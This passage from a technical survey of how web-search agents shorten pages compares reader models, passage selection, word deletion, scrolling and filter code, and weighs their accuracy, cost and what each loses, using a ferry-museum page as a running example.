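| Collect all information about the ferries. | A long overview of five ships | Whatever the reader model finds minor |
| Find the ferry launched in 1931. The overall question is who designed it and whether its tonnage is certain. | The row, the footnote and the designer | Routes, crews and the other ferries |

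A narrow goal gives the shortest extract and makes it easy to tell whether the page answered it. It works well when the agent needs something specific, such as confirmation of a date. With a broad goal, the reader model still has to leave out most of the page, but it has less guidance about what to omit. A broad goal suits a first look at an unfamiliar page better than a search for one fact.

Attaching the overall question to the goal gives the reader model a clear task and some indication of what the agent will need next. Even a long question adds only a hundred tokens or so to a request that already contains the whole page. However, the reader model may try to answer the overall question itself and return a guess instead of evidence. A question with many clues, as in BrowseComp, may also lead it to keep every passage that faintly matches one of them. An explicit instruction such as "answer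 only the first sentence, and also keep any facts that bear on the second" can reduce both problems. The method still can't cover needs that aren't in the question, such as those raised by a clue the agent discovers three pages later.

Goals can also presuppose their answer. "Confirm that the Maren measured 780 tons" can lead the reader model to just find the number and agree. Asking "What tonnage does the page give for the Maren, and with what reservations?" also prompts it to report the footnote. When a goal concerns a table, it helps to ask for the value with its row, column heading, unit and notes. TRAVERSE accepts several addresses in one call but applies the same question to every page. If a question written for the museum's page doesn't suit a shipping register, separate calls work better.

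Another approach is to put the breadth into the template instead of relying on the agent for it. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for search with images, prompts its summarizer for the main content of the page, explicitly including parts unrelated to the question, and for anything that helps answer it. On the museum's page, such a summary might mention that the museum describes the history of each ferry. The agent would then know where to return when it needs the designer's name, even if the summary left it out.

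VistaHop allows only five sentences for both main points and exact evidence, and the reader model sees only the first 30,000 characters of the page. At 25 words each, five sentences make 125 words from a text of more than 5,000, so a footnote would seldom be included. A separate field for the page's other contents would leave those five sentences free. One line would be enough, such as "also covers routes, crews and the history of each ferry".

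All this advice is based on reasoning about how the tools work. No published experiment seems to have changed only the wording of the goal while keeping the pages, reader model and agent the same. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with BrowseComp-Plus, which has fixed documents and marked passages. A tester could send each document to the same reader model with a narrow goal, a broad goal and a goal with the full question attached, then count the marked passages kept in the extracts and measure the extracts' length.

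### What extraction adds to accuracy

There is better evidence on whether extraction helps at all. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent in four versions, with extraction on or off and with either a standard set of browser tools or NestBrowse's simpler set of four (search, visit, click and fill). The tests were the 103 text-only GAIA questions and the 100 XBench-DeepSearch questions. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages.

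| Version | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tools, whole pages | 48 of 103 (46.6%) | 40 of 100 |
| Simpler tools, whole pages | 57 of 103 (55.3%) | 40 of 100 |
| Standard tools, extraction | 62 of 103 (60.2%) | 61 of 100 |
| Simpler tools, extraction | 76 of 103 (73.8%) | 71 of 100 |

With about 100 questions per test, chance alone can move a score by several points. If p₁ and p₂ are two scores on n questions, written as fractions, the standard error of their difference is roughly

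SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the first GAIA comparison, the standard error is 6.9 points and the gain of 13.6 points could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 27.1. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with their intervals in brackets.

| Change | GAIA | XBench | Both tests pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding extraction to the standard tools | 13.6 (0.1 to 27.1) | 21.0 (7.5 to 34.5) | 17.2 (7.7 to 26.8) |
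| Adding extraction to the simpler tools | 18.4 (5.6 to 31.3) | 31.0 (17.9 to 44.1) | 24.6 (15.4 to 33.9) |
| Simplifying the tools, whole pages | 8.7 (−4.9 to 22.3) | 0.0 (−13.6 to 13.6) | 4.4 (−5.2 to 14.1) |

Extraction clearly helped this agent, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The simpler tools made no measurable difference as long as whole pages filled the context. Li and colleagues describe the two effects as additive, but on XBench the combined gain was 31 points, while the separate gains added up to 21. There are too few questions to tell whether the two changes reinforce each other. The intervals are calculated as if the runs in each pair were independent, but the versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably give narrower intervals.

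The experiment doesn't show why the agent improved. An agent with extracts has less irrelevant text in front of it, and it can also take more steps before its context is full. Li and colleagues stress the first explanation, but the scores can't separate the two. They also didn't test a way of shortening the pages that takes less computation, such as keeping the paragraphs that share words with the goal. They compared extraction with a browser's full output, which probably included many labels for links and buttons, so clean Markdown might have been a stronger baseline. The results are good evidence for giving this agent extracts instead of whole pages, but they don't show that it needs the three-field template, or even a second model call.

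### How much room an extract may take

The text that NestBrowse processed, including everything in the page-reading loop, passed 128,000 tokens after about 20 calls, when about 85% of the tasks were still unfinished. The agent's own context, which Li and colleagues tracked separately, stayed within the limit throughout.

An average of 6,400 tokens per call is close to the length of a typical BrowseComp-Plus document, so pages of ordinary length can fill a context this quickly. Li and colleagues project from the token counts that without extraction the runs would have stopped at that point. An agent that received whole pages might have opened fewer of them or needed to revisit them less often, but it could hardly have made the 100 calls that the experiment allowed.

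By the same arithmetic, if 100 calls have to fit into 128,000 tokens, each call can add at most 1,280 tokens on average, including search results and the agent's reasoning. The 1,500-token extracts assumed so far would already be too long, and several paragraphs of evidence can easily exceed that. A tool for long searches therefore needs a length limit, which the visit template lacks. To stay within the limit, the tool should shorten the summary before the evidence, because the agent can summarize good evidence itself but can't recover missing evidence from a summary.

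Shorter extracts aren't enough for agents that make many calls at once. In *Search More, Think Less*, the agent averaged 3.5 tool calls per step over 60.4 steps on BrowseComp, or about 211 calls per question. Dividing a 128,000-token context among those calls would leave about 600 tokens for each. When its context is full, this agent updates its plan from everything it has read, then drops all the text before the new plan, including the extracts.

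## Choosing the model that reads the page

An extract-by-goal tool can send the page to almost any language model. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro is the agent, and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash summarizes the search results. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) uses a large separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, in its page tool. In NestBrowse and SimpleSearch-VL, the agent model also reads the page, in a second call. A separate reader can also be larger than the agent. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, as the reader for small search agents.

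| | Small cheap model | Large separate model | Agent model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Most likely to miss or misread something | Good without further training | Depends on the agent; training can improve it |
| Price per page | Lowest | Medium to high | High if the agent is a leading commercial model |
| Delay | Short | Longer | Depends on the agent, but needs no second service |
| Training | Cheap to fine-tune | Has to run throughout the agent's training | One model learns both jobs |

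### What one reading costs

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scanned financial records, gives list prices for the models it used. At those prices, reading the museum's page of 12,000 tokens and writing an extract of 1,500 tokens costs between half a cent and eight cents:

| Reader | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One page | 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
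| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 7.8 cents | $7.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | 1.5 cents | $1.46 |
| DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 | 0.5 cents | $0.54 |

Suppose the agent model is Opus. Putting the whole page into its context costs 6 cents at first and then 0.24 cents at each later step, because repeated input is discounted. An extract costs 0.75 cents and then 0.03 cents per step, plus the price of the reader call. If Opus also reads the page, the extract saves money only after about 12 further steps. If Gemini 3.8 Flash reads it, the extract is cheaper from the start, at 2.2 cents compared with 6 for the whole page.

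An agent that takes 10 steps and gets 10 results at each one needs 100 reader calls, as the forecasting paper points out. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) found that processing search results used most of the tokens in most of the research methods it tested. A cheap reader can keep this processing from making up most of the cost. In *VeriTrace* (2026), one version of a research agent cost $1.96 per query, of which $0.23 went to the cheap model that read pages, filtered results and updated the agent's graph of findings. Doubling that model's price would add about 12% to the total, so such a budget has room for a better reader.

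*FS-Researcher* (2026) measured the saving from a cheaper reader by comparing a GPT-5 agent that read whole pages with the same agent reading summaries by GPT-5-mini. On 10 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for long reports, the summaries cut the cost of gathering material from $3.77 to $2.00 per question. The score barely changed, from 51.18 to 51.14, where 50 means that a report is as good as the reference report. With whole pages, gathering and writing together cost $6.10 per question, so the saving on a whole report is about 29%, compared with 47% for gathering alone. Ten questions are too few to rule out a loss of quality. A long report can also score well even if it lacks a single figure that a BrowseComp question might depend on.

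That experiment compared a cheap reader with no reader. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) came closer to testing the effect of price alone, with an agent that summarizes its material whenever its context is full. On 20 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 and the far cheaper GPT-5-nano did comparably well as summarizers, but 20 questions are too few to rule out a difference of up to 30 points.

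A reader call also makes the agent wait. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that condense their own history. On one benchmark, versions of a Qwen agent that used about a third as many tokens as the version that condensed nothing took 20–80% longer. A page tool can limit the delay by reading several pages at once, but only if the agent requests them together.

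### Stronger and weaker readers

Li and colleagues tested the reader's effect on accuracy directly. They kept the trained 30B NestBrowse agent fixed, changed only the model that read the pages, and ran each version on the same 100 BrowseComp questions:

| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| NestBrowse-4B | 24 |
| NestBrowse-30B, the agent model itself | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 |

The agent scored 11 points lower with the 4B reader. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 12.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 1.5-point gain to a 23.5-point loss. The result is suggestive, and comparing the two versions question by question might settle it. If their results differed on 25 questions or fewer, an 11-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

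The 120B reader added only one correct answer. Either a larger reader no longer helped at that point, or the 30B model's training in extraction made up for its smaller size. The 4B and 30B models need roughly the same amount of computation per token, because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but the 4B model takes up less memory.

*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) ran a similar test with a 4B agent on GAIA's 103 text-only questions. The agent scored 60.1% with Qwen3-14B as the reader, 61.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 62.1% with GPT-5. Each one-point difference is about one correct answer. The paper treats the differences as evidence that the reader is a bottleneck, but they are too small to show that.

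When the readers also received the user's question, the gap between them grew to 10 points (59% versus 69%). In some of these cases, the reader solved the task itself and put the answer in the extract, but the paper attributes most of the improvement to better extracts even with those cases excluded. This supports attaching the overall question to the goal when building a tool, since it doesn't matter there which of the two models finds the answer. The developers withheld the question in their main experiments because the distinction matters when measuring the agent.

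Size seems to matter more among very small readers. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models in which one condensed a document for a given question and the other answered from the result. On synthetic patient records, enlarging the reader from 1.5B to 7B raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70B to 405B raised it by 12%. The reader's model family mattered even more than its size, and using the same family for both roles brought no advantage. Most of these models were older ones that don't reason before answering, and each pair exchanged only a single message, so the figures may not apply to a long search.

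The larger readers also wrote shorter extracts, which saves the agent tokens at every later step. The 7B model's extracts were 4.6 times more concise than the 1.5B model's. He and colleagues estimate that the 7B model needed only 1.3% more computation, but they base this on the model's size and the number of tokens it writes. This leaves out the computation needed to read the page, which is usually much longer than the extract. Reading it takes a 7B model nearly five times as much computation as a 1.5B model.

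The same paper offers a way to compare readers without running an agent. It estimates mutual information, which here measures how closely an extract is tied to its own page. For an extract z of page x, in a collection of N pages, the score is

log [ p(z | x) / ((1/N) Σ p(z | xₗ)) ]

where p(z | x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the extract after reading page x, and the sum runs over all N pages. The estimate for a reader is the average over its extracts. A vague extract that would fit any page scores close to 0, and the maximum is log N. An extract of the museum's page could reach the maximum just by naming the five ferries, with or without the asterisk. In the paper's tests on financial filings, 3B readers already came close to the ceiling. The measure can therefore weed out poor readers, but it may not separate two good ones.

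### Agents that read their own pages

Dai and colleagues call the second call to the agent model "self-summary". They compared their trained 8B agent's own extracts with those of two separate readers from the same model family, neither of which they had trained for the task. The scores are percentages on four tests that combine images with web search:

| Reader | Machines (agent + reader) | MMSearch | BrowseComp-VL | FVQA | LiveVQA | Average |
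|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent itself | 1 + 0 | 77.2 | 59 | 76 | 67 | 69.8 |
| Agent itself | 2 + 0 | 77.8 | 58 | 76 | 67 | 69.7 |
| Separate 8B | 1 + 1 | 76.6 | 56 | 71 | 68 | 67.9 |
| Separate 30B | 1 + 1 | 77.8 | 53 | 71 | 67 | 67.2 |

The advantage of self-summary comes almost entirely from BrowseComp-VL and FVQA. Three of the tests used samples of 100 questions, and the 95% margin for a difference between two averages is about 6 points. The experiment therefore can't show that self-summary is more accurate, but there is no sign that it is worse.

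With two machines, self-summary was 28.5% faster than using a separate 8B reader. This is probably because self-summary lets both machines take on whatever work is waiting, whereas a machine reserved for the reader sits idle when there are no pages to read.

If the 30B reader really did worse, the agent's training could explain why. Dai and colleagues trained the agent with its own extracts, so it could adapt its goals and its use of the replies to one particular reader. Suppose the agent has learned that the goal "ferry launched in 1931" returns the whole row of the museum's table. A stronger reader might follow the same goal more literally and return only "Maren". The agent would then have to revisit the page for the tonnage, or might answer without it.

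The results of *AgentCPM-Explore* support the same conclusion. The 4B agent scored 62.1% with GPT-5 as the reader before reinforcement learning, and 63.9% with Qwen3-14B after training with that reader. The developers conclude that a well-matched agent and reader do better than an agent with a stronger reader, but the difference is about two questions, and the training may simply have made the agent better at searching. Testing the trained agent with GPT-5 as the reader would help separate these explanations.

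### Training search and extraction together

A separate reader has to run throughout the agent's training, because the agent learns by making thousands of searches. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes running Qwen3-32B on eight A100 chips to summarize pages. A typical training run involved 10,000 to 25,000 text searches, each with up to six pages to summarize. Text search was the main bottleneck in time and cost.

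NestBrowse trains one model for both jobs. Li and colleagues first record complete runs, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the extracts. They then train the model to reproduce this text one token at a time, by minimizing

L = λ_out L_out + λ_in L_in

L_out is the loss on the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and L_in is the loss on the extracts, given the goal and a segment of the page. Each sums −log p over the recorded tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Both weights λ are 1 by default. After training, the model extracted relevant content more accurately, as judged by GPT-4.1.

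Li and colleagues keep a run for training only if its format is valid, its tool calls work and its final answer is correct. They don't check the extracts, because they want to keep varied examples and avoid brittle hand-written rules. As with QUEST's training data, the model can therefore learn from extracts that left something out. They also discard runs with faultless extracts if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from them.

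A developer can also train the reader to produce better output. *AgentCPM-Explore* fine-tuned a small reader on summaries by a stronger model, which raised the agent's GAIA score from 58.1% to 60.4%. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a 2B model to summarize an agent's history. A second model reconstructs the history from the summary, and a third judges how much was recovered and whether anything was made up. For a page reader, the judge could check for passages marked as evidence, including footnotes, even if the agent didn't need them for its final answer.

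### One score for two models

The same NestBrowse agent answered between 24 and 36 questions correctly, depending on its reader. If another agent scored 30 with a different reader, nobody could tell from the scores which agent searched better. The results in *Search, Do not Guess* likewise depend partly on a 32B reader, although its agents are much smaller. With self-summary, replacing the agent model also replaces the reader, so a better score may come from better searching, better reading or both.

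*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) used summarizers of about the agent's own size, so that a stronger model could not make decisions for the agent and inflate its score. This removes the most obvious source of help, but models of equal size can still differ in how well they read. Giving every agent the same reader favours an agent that trained with that reader. Published results should name the reader and its prompt, and preferably give each agent's score both with its usual reader and with a common one.

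## Returning passages, searching the page or filtering it with code

A tool can shorten a page without having a second model write a report on it. It can return the best-matching passages word for word, or delete the less informative words. The agent can also open the page and search it, or write a short program that prints the parts it needs. Most of these methods copy text instead of writing it, so they can't misquote the Maren's tonnage, but they can still omit the footnote that marks it as an estimate.

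### Selecting passages

Passage selection needs the same input as a reader model, a page and a goal. On the museum's page it works like this:

1. The program splits the 12,000 tokens into passages, say 40 passages of 300 tokens.
2. A scoring model rates how well each passage matches the goal.
3. The program takes the highest-scoring passages until it reaches a length limit. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, it takes five.
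4. It returns the five passages word for word, preferably in page order and with their headings.

Many tools score passages with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the passage's vector p and the goal's vector g:

score(p, g) = (p · g) / (|p| |g|)

A reranker is slower but usually more accurate. It reads the goal and the passage together, so it can connect "launched" with the column heading "Year of launch".

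For the goal "find the ferry launched in 1931", the passage containing the table should score high. The footnote probably won't, because a note such as "estimated from the builder's drawings" doesn't mention a ferry, a launch or a year. The agent would then see an asterisk without its explanation. The sentence about Ingrid Dahl mentions the Maren, but the agent doesn't know the ferry's name yet and can't include it in the goal, so a passage about another ferry's launch could easily score higher.

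A builder can prevent the first loss by attaching each footnote to its table before splitting the page. Fixing the second requires another call with "Maren" in the goal.

*Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) compared passages with whole pages on CRAG, a benchmark that uses web pages. The same reranker scored both, and Qwen3-32B answered from as much of the text as fitted within a token limit. Passages scored 3.5–8.2 percentage points higher at limits from 256 to 6,144 tokens. At limits up to 768 tokens, they scored 6–9 points higher even when the pages containing the answer came first, because a whole page fills much of the limit with unrelated text. This is good evidence for using passages over whole pages at the same length, but it doesn't show whether a reader model would have done better still.

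Shorter passages contain less irrelevant text but lose context. In a test of memory for long conversations, *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that single sentences scored 6.6 points below longer chunks with the same total number of tokens. Some of the passages a tool selects may also be useless. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) took the five top-ranked passages for each of 20 questions about research, and annotators found nothing relevant in 53 of the 100 passages.

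Some tools therefore add a second round of selection within the passages. Provence, one of the systems tested in *ACL-Verbatim*, removes irrelevant sentences. Others ask a language model to copy out the relevant spans, and a program can then reject any span that doesn't occur on the page, much as WebGPT's quote command did. The second round can also lose the footnote again. Provence reads 512 tokens at a time, so a long table and its note may be read separately, and the note would then look irrelevant.

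### Deleting words without a question

In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) shorten a text word by word, without using a goal or a question. They first gave GPT-4 chunks of public meeting transcripts, each up to 512 tokens long, and told it to compress them only by removing words. A program then compared the shortened chunks with the originals and labelled each original word "preserve" or "discard". GPT-4 sometimes changed or reordered words anyway, so the program allowed for small differences, and the researchers removed the examples that matched worst.

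They then trained a small model to predict these labels. The model reads the words on both sides of word xᵢ, represents the word in its context as a vector hᵢ, and calculates the probability of each label:

p(xᵢ) = softmax(W hᵢ + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training, and softmax turns the results into two probabilities that add up to 1. To keep a fraction τ of N words, the program takes the τN words with the highest probability of "preserve" and leaves them in their original order.

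The museum's page has about 9,000 words, and an extract of 1,500 tokens has room for about 1,125, so τ is 0.125 and the program deletes seven of every eight words. A sentence can still be clear after these deletions, as "Ingrid Dahl designed Maren" is. A table is more fragile, because deleting one cell can shift the values after it into the wrong columns. Nothing directs the model to keep launch years rather than the names of crew members, either. Keeping the names could help with a later question, but it wastes space on the current one.

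An extract can be inaccurate even when it copies only original words. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an agenda item recommends three resolutions. GPT-4's shortened version keeps the words "adopt three resolutions" but lists only two, omitting the one on joining the Victory Pace program.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the answering model, the method lost almost nothing on questions about meetings. The score was 86.9% with transcripts shortened to a third and 87.8% with the full text. It did worse on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, when the limit was 2,000 tokens:

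| Text given to the model | Single-document questions | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, about 10,300 tokens on average | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| LongLLMLingua, which uses the question | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which doesn't | 29.8 | 39.1 |

Pan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to one of them using the question. They trained only on meetings, which may also have contributed, although adding 50,000 examples from another source raised the average score by only 0.4 points. The answering model dates from 2023, and newer models may handle broken sentences better.

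The main advantages are speed and reuse. Compressing a meeting transcript of about 3,000 tokens took half a second or less on an older data-center chip, and the result can be used for any number of questions. But an extract-by-goal tool already has a goal, and this approach ignores that useful information.

### Opening, scrolling and finding

The agent can also read a page itself, one part at a time. OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models with a browser tool that has three functions. "Search" returns a list of results. "Open" shows a chosen number of lines from a page, starting at a chosen line. The agent scrolls by calling "open" again with a different starting line. "Find" returns exact matches of a string on the page. The agent cites sources by line number, which makes its claims easy to trace.

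Agents from 2026 still use this design. *OpenResearcher* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-120B with these functions to produce example searches for training, and *RIVO* (2026) gives them to a 4B agent. In *CORE* (2026), the tool's instructions recommend "find" to reach the right part of a long document.

On the museum's page, three calls could answer all of the agent's questions:

1. Open the page at the top. The table shows that the ferry launched in 1931 is the Maren and that its tonnage is 780*.
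2. Find "Maren". The matches include the sentence about Ingrid Dahl.
3. Find "\*". The matches include the footnote.

The second call works because the agent searches for a name it has just learned. A search for "designer" would return nothing if the museum had written that Dahl "drew the plans".

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserAgent*, argue that agents should read pages this way instead of depending on external summarizers. A summarizer turns a page into a short fixed text, so the agent can no longer explore the page, and the extra model calls are expensive. They also think relying on summarizers is a shortcut that keeps the agent from learning to find and combine information itself. Their own 7B agent scrolls, clicks and types.

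BrowserAgent still condenses what it reads. At each step it receives the current view of the page, a list of its earlier actions and the conclusions it has written down, but not earlier views. If it notes "the ferry launched in 1931 is the Maren" and scrolls on, it has to scroll back to see the asterisk. Its advantage over a separate reader is that it has the user's whole question when it decides what to write down.

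The agent's average score on six sets of questions rose from 0.343 with a limit of 6 steps to 0.407 with a limit of 30. It took only 4.3 steps on average even with the higher limit, so the gain probably comes from a minority of harder questions. In an earlier training stage, the written conclusions raised the average from 0.348 to 0.392.

Yu and colleagues ran these tests on a stored copy of Wikipedia. The results show that a small model can learn to read pages for itself, but not whether this works better than using a summarizer, because the tests didn't compare scrolling with a summarizer in the same agent.

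Li and colleagues argue the opposite in the NestBrowse paper, saying that scrolling and in-page search only limit how much of a page the agent sees at once and don't help it find what it needs. Arithmetic supports them on scrolling. Suppose the agent goes through the museum's page in four windows of 3,000 tokens, and each window stays in its context. By the fourth call it has processed 3,000 + 6,000 + 9,000 + 12,000 = 30,000 tokens, and the whole page is in its context anyway. Scrolling saves tokens only if the agent stops early or, like BrowserAgent, drops the earlier views.

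The argument is weaker for "find", which returns a few matching lines from anywhere on the page. Li and colleagues didn't test either function separately. Scrolling works only if the agent asks for the next window, and Petrova and colleagues found that agents don't always do so.

### Using relevance to order a text search

A text search can also return too much. If "Maren" occurs in 200 lines and the tool shows 30, the sentence about Dahl may not be among them. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) addresses this problem with an agent called RARG, which searches a collection of documents with ripgrep, a fast program for finding text patterns. RARG uses relevance to decide where the program looks first:

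1. The agent passes on the question, and an embedding model ranks the documents. The program saves a list of the top 10,000.
2. The agent writes a search pattern, such as a name or a year.
3. Ripgrep goes through the documents one at a time in ranked order and stops after 30 matches.

A second version also gives the agent ten relevant paragraphs as a starting point. A third, RARG++, includes these paragraphs, collects up to 500 matches, scores them against the question and the agent's keywords, and shows the best 30. With passage selection, the agent never sees passages that score poorly, whereas RARG's agent can still find them with a more specific pattern if the document is on the list.

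These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus:

| Agent | Correct answers | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search only | 55 | 68.0 |
| Text search only | 78 | 99.1 |
| RARG, ranked documents | 80 | 29.8 |
| RARG+, with starting paragraphs | 81 | 29.6 |
| RARG++, with ranked matches | 84 | 23.9 |

The gain in accuracy over plain text search, from 78 to 84, could be chance, since the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 11 points. The drop from 99 tool calls to 24 is much more convincing. The 25-point gap between embedding search and the first version of RARG is also too large to be chance. Because both use the same embedding model, the gap suggests that the model's rankings help more when they guide a search than when they determine what the agent may read. But part of the gap may come from RARG's ability to open a document at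 a chosen line, which the embedding agent lacked.

Exact matching works less well in large collections. RARG++'s score fell from 84 to 79 when its developers added 900,000 long documents. They attribute the drop to accidental matches, since a year or a common name appears in many unrelated texts.

The experiments cover collections, but the idea would be easy to apply to a single page. A "find" function could accept a goal along with the search string and rank the matching lines by relevance to that goal. A search for "Maren" with the goal "who designed it" should then put the sentence about Dahl near the top, even if that sentence says "drew the plans" rather than "designed".

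### Filtering with code

With filter code, the agent model writes a small program, which runs over the fetched page in an isolated environment. Only what the program prints enters the agent's context. For the museum's page, three lines of Python are enough:

```
for line in page.splitlines():
    if "Year of launch" in line or "1931" in line:
        print(line)
```

The program prints the table's heading row, the Maren's row and any other line that mentions 1931. It would work equally well on a register of 10,000 ships. If the agent doesn't know the column headings, it can print the first few lines of the page before writing the filter.

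Anthropic added this method to its search and fetch tools in February 2026 as "dynamic filtering" and recommends it for structured data, long documents and PDFs. Anthropic's *Aumentare la precisione e l'efficacia delle ricerche sul web* (2026), the Italian edition of the post that introduced the feature, gives results for two models on two benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. BrowseComp measures accuracy. DeepSearchQA has questions with many correct answers and uses an F1 score, which rewards finding all of them without adding wrong ones.

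| Benchmark | Model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

Anthropic summarizes these results as an average improvement of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. The 11% must mean percentage points, because the four gains average 11.0 points. The average gain relative to the scores without filtering is about 25%.

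These gains are large, but they are measured against agents that the post describes as loading full HTML files into their context. Some of the improvement may come from removing menus and markup, which a good converter also does. The post doesn't compare filter code with a reader model.

Filtering with code can raise the bill even when it reduces input tokens, because the model has to write the code, and output tokens cost more. Weighted by price, token use fell for Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks but rose for Opus 4.6. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, an output token costs as much as five input tokens, so 48,000 extra output tokens cancel a saving of 240,000 input tokens. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so writing a 500-token program costs about as much as reading one such page once. Filtering therefore saves money mainly on long pages, or on pages that would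 otherwise stay in the context for many steps.

The search company Perplexity extended the idea to the search itself in *Rethinking search as code generation* (June 2026). According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines*, the system has three layers: a model that plans the search and writes a Python program, an isolated environment that runs it, and a library of separate functions for retrieving, filtering, deduplicating and reranking results. One program can run many searches in parallel and pass only the useful results to the model.

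Perplexity tested the system on 200 critical software vulnerabilities. For each one, the agent had to find the vendor's official advisory, the affected product and the version that fixed the problem. Its program ran searches adapted to how each vendor writes its bulletins, looked for gaps and searched again, then checked that vulnerability, product and version belonged together. The agent completed the task with 85% fewer tokens than Perplexity's standard system.

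This task suits code unusually well because vulnerabilities have standard identifiers and each vendor's bulletins tend to follow a pattern. On broader benchmarks, Perplexity's gains over its standard system ranged from 5.5 points on BrowseComp to 19.8 on DeepSearchQA. The standard system already scored about 79% on BrowseComp, which left less room for improvement. Anthropic's models gained more on BrowseComp than on DeepSearchQA, so code doesn't consistently help more on one of the two benchmarks.

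### Where code works and where it fails

Code works best when the format of the text is known. It can pick rows from a regular table, find a serial number, or count and sort thousands of entries without the errors a language model might make. Even then, it can hide uncertainty in the data. A program that sorts the museum's ferries by tonnage has to turn "780*" into a number, and the easiest way is to strip the asterisk. The agent then gets a correctly sorted list in which the Maren's tonnage looks certain. Keeping the original cell next to the cleaned value preserves the asterisk.

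Filtering with code fails most often when the page states a fact in words the code doesn't search for. A filter for "designer" or "designed by" misses "drew the plans", and one for "1931" misses "two years after the crash of 1929". The program runs without an error and prints nothing, just as it would if the fact weren't on the page. A reader model would probably recognize both phrases.

A word search can fail when the query and the target share too few words. When Petrova and colleagues searched for files using the words of 500 software problem reports, the file that needed changing was absent from the results in 44.2% of cases. In one case, the file's path had no word in common with the report. The search kept at most 50 files, which may explain some of the misses. A full web page also offers more words to match than a file's path.

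In about 14% of cases, no file path shared a word with the report, and the ranking method returned the unranked list instead of nothing. Similarly, if a page tool's filter prints nothing, the tool can return the best-scoring passages or send the page to a reader model, and tell the agent that it did so.

The table compares these methods with a reader model's report.

| Method | Who decides what is relevant | Original wording | Typical loss |
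|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model's report | Reader model, using the goal | In the evidence, if the tool returns any | Details outside the goal; exact values in paraphrases |
| Passage selection | Scoring model, using the goal | Yes | Footnotes and sentences that have little in common with the goal |
| Word deletion | Small trained model, without a goal | Single words, but not whole sentences | Table cells, list items and qualifying words |
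| Scrolling | Agent model, while reading | Yes, as long as the view stays in the context | Everything below the point where the agent stops |
| Finding a string | Agent model, by choosing the string | Yes | Facts in other words |
| Relevance-ordered search | Agent model chooses the pattern, embedding model the order | Yes | Facts in other words; matches beyond the display limit |
| Filter code | Agent model, through its program | Usually, unless the program changes values | Facts in unexpected words; marks removed during cleaning |

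## What the reader leaves out of the page

A reader model or filter can omit text from the converted page that is relevant to the agent's question and that the agent needs when it asks. Many of these omissions don't show up in the agent's final score, because the agent may find the same fact elsewhere after more searching. To measure them, a tester has to record the extraction step's input and compare it with the output.

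### Supporting passages that never arrive

In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept such a record for a DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agent working on BrowseComp-Plus. Each search followed a fixed sequence that retrieved up to 20 documents, kept up to 10 after reranking, and extracted one passage from each. A very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, chose the passages. In the full run, it scored about 290 passages per call and could return at most 10.

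The researchers then worked out which passages the agent should have received:

1. They took 128 questions and collected every passage that the extraction step had considered from documents marked as supporting by the benchmark's annotators.
2. A language model labelled a passage as supporting only if it explicitly backed the reference answer or established a condition stated in the question. The model had to quote the words that did so.
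3. They threw out labels whose quotation didn't occur in the passage, and a second pass checked the rest against the question and answer.

This gave 370 supporting passages for 92 of the questions. The other 36 questions had none.

| What happened to the passage | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It reached the agent the first time the extraction step considered it | 153 | 41.4% |
| It reached the agent later in the search | 59 | 15.9% |
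| It never reached the agent | 158 | 42.7% |

Delivery recall is the share of these available passages that the agent received:

delivery recall = supporting passages delivered / supporting passages available to the extraction step

The agent received 212 of the 370 available supporting passages, or 57.3%. The average across questions is higher, at 65.1%, because questions with many supporting passages tended to lose a larger share of them. The agent received all of the available support on 30 questions and none of it on seven. Of the 217 passages left out at first, only 27% reached the agent later as it kept searching.

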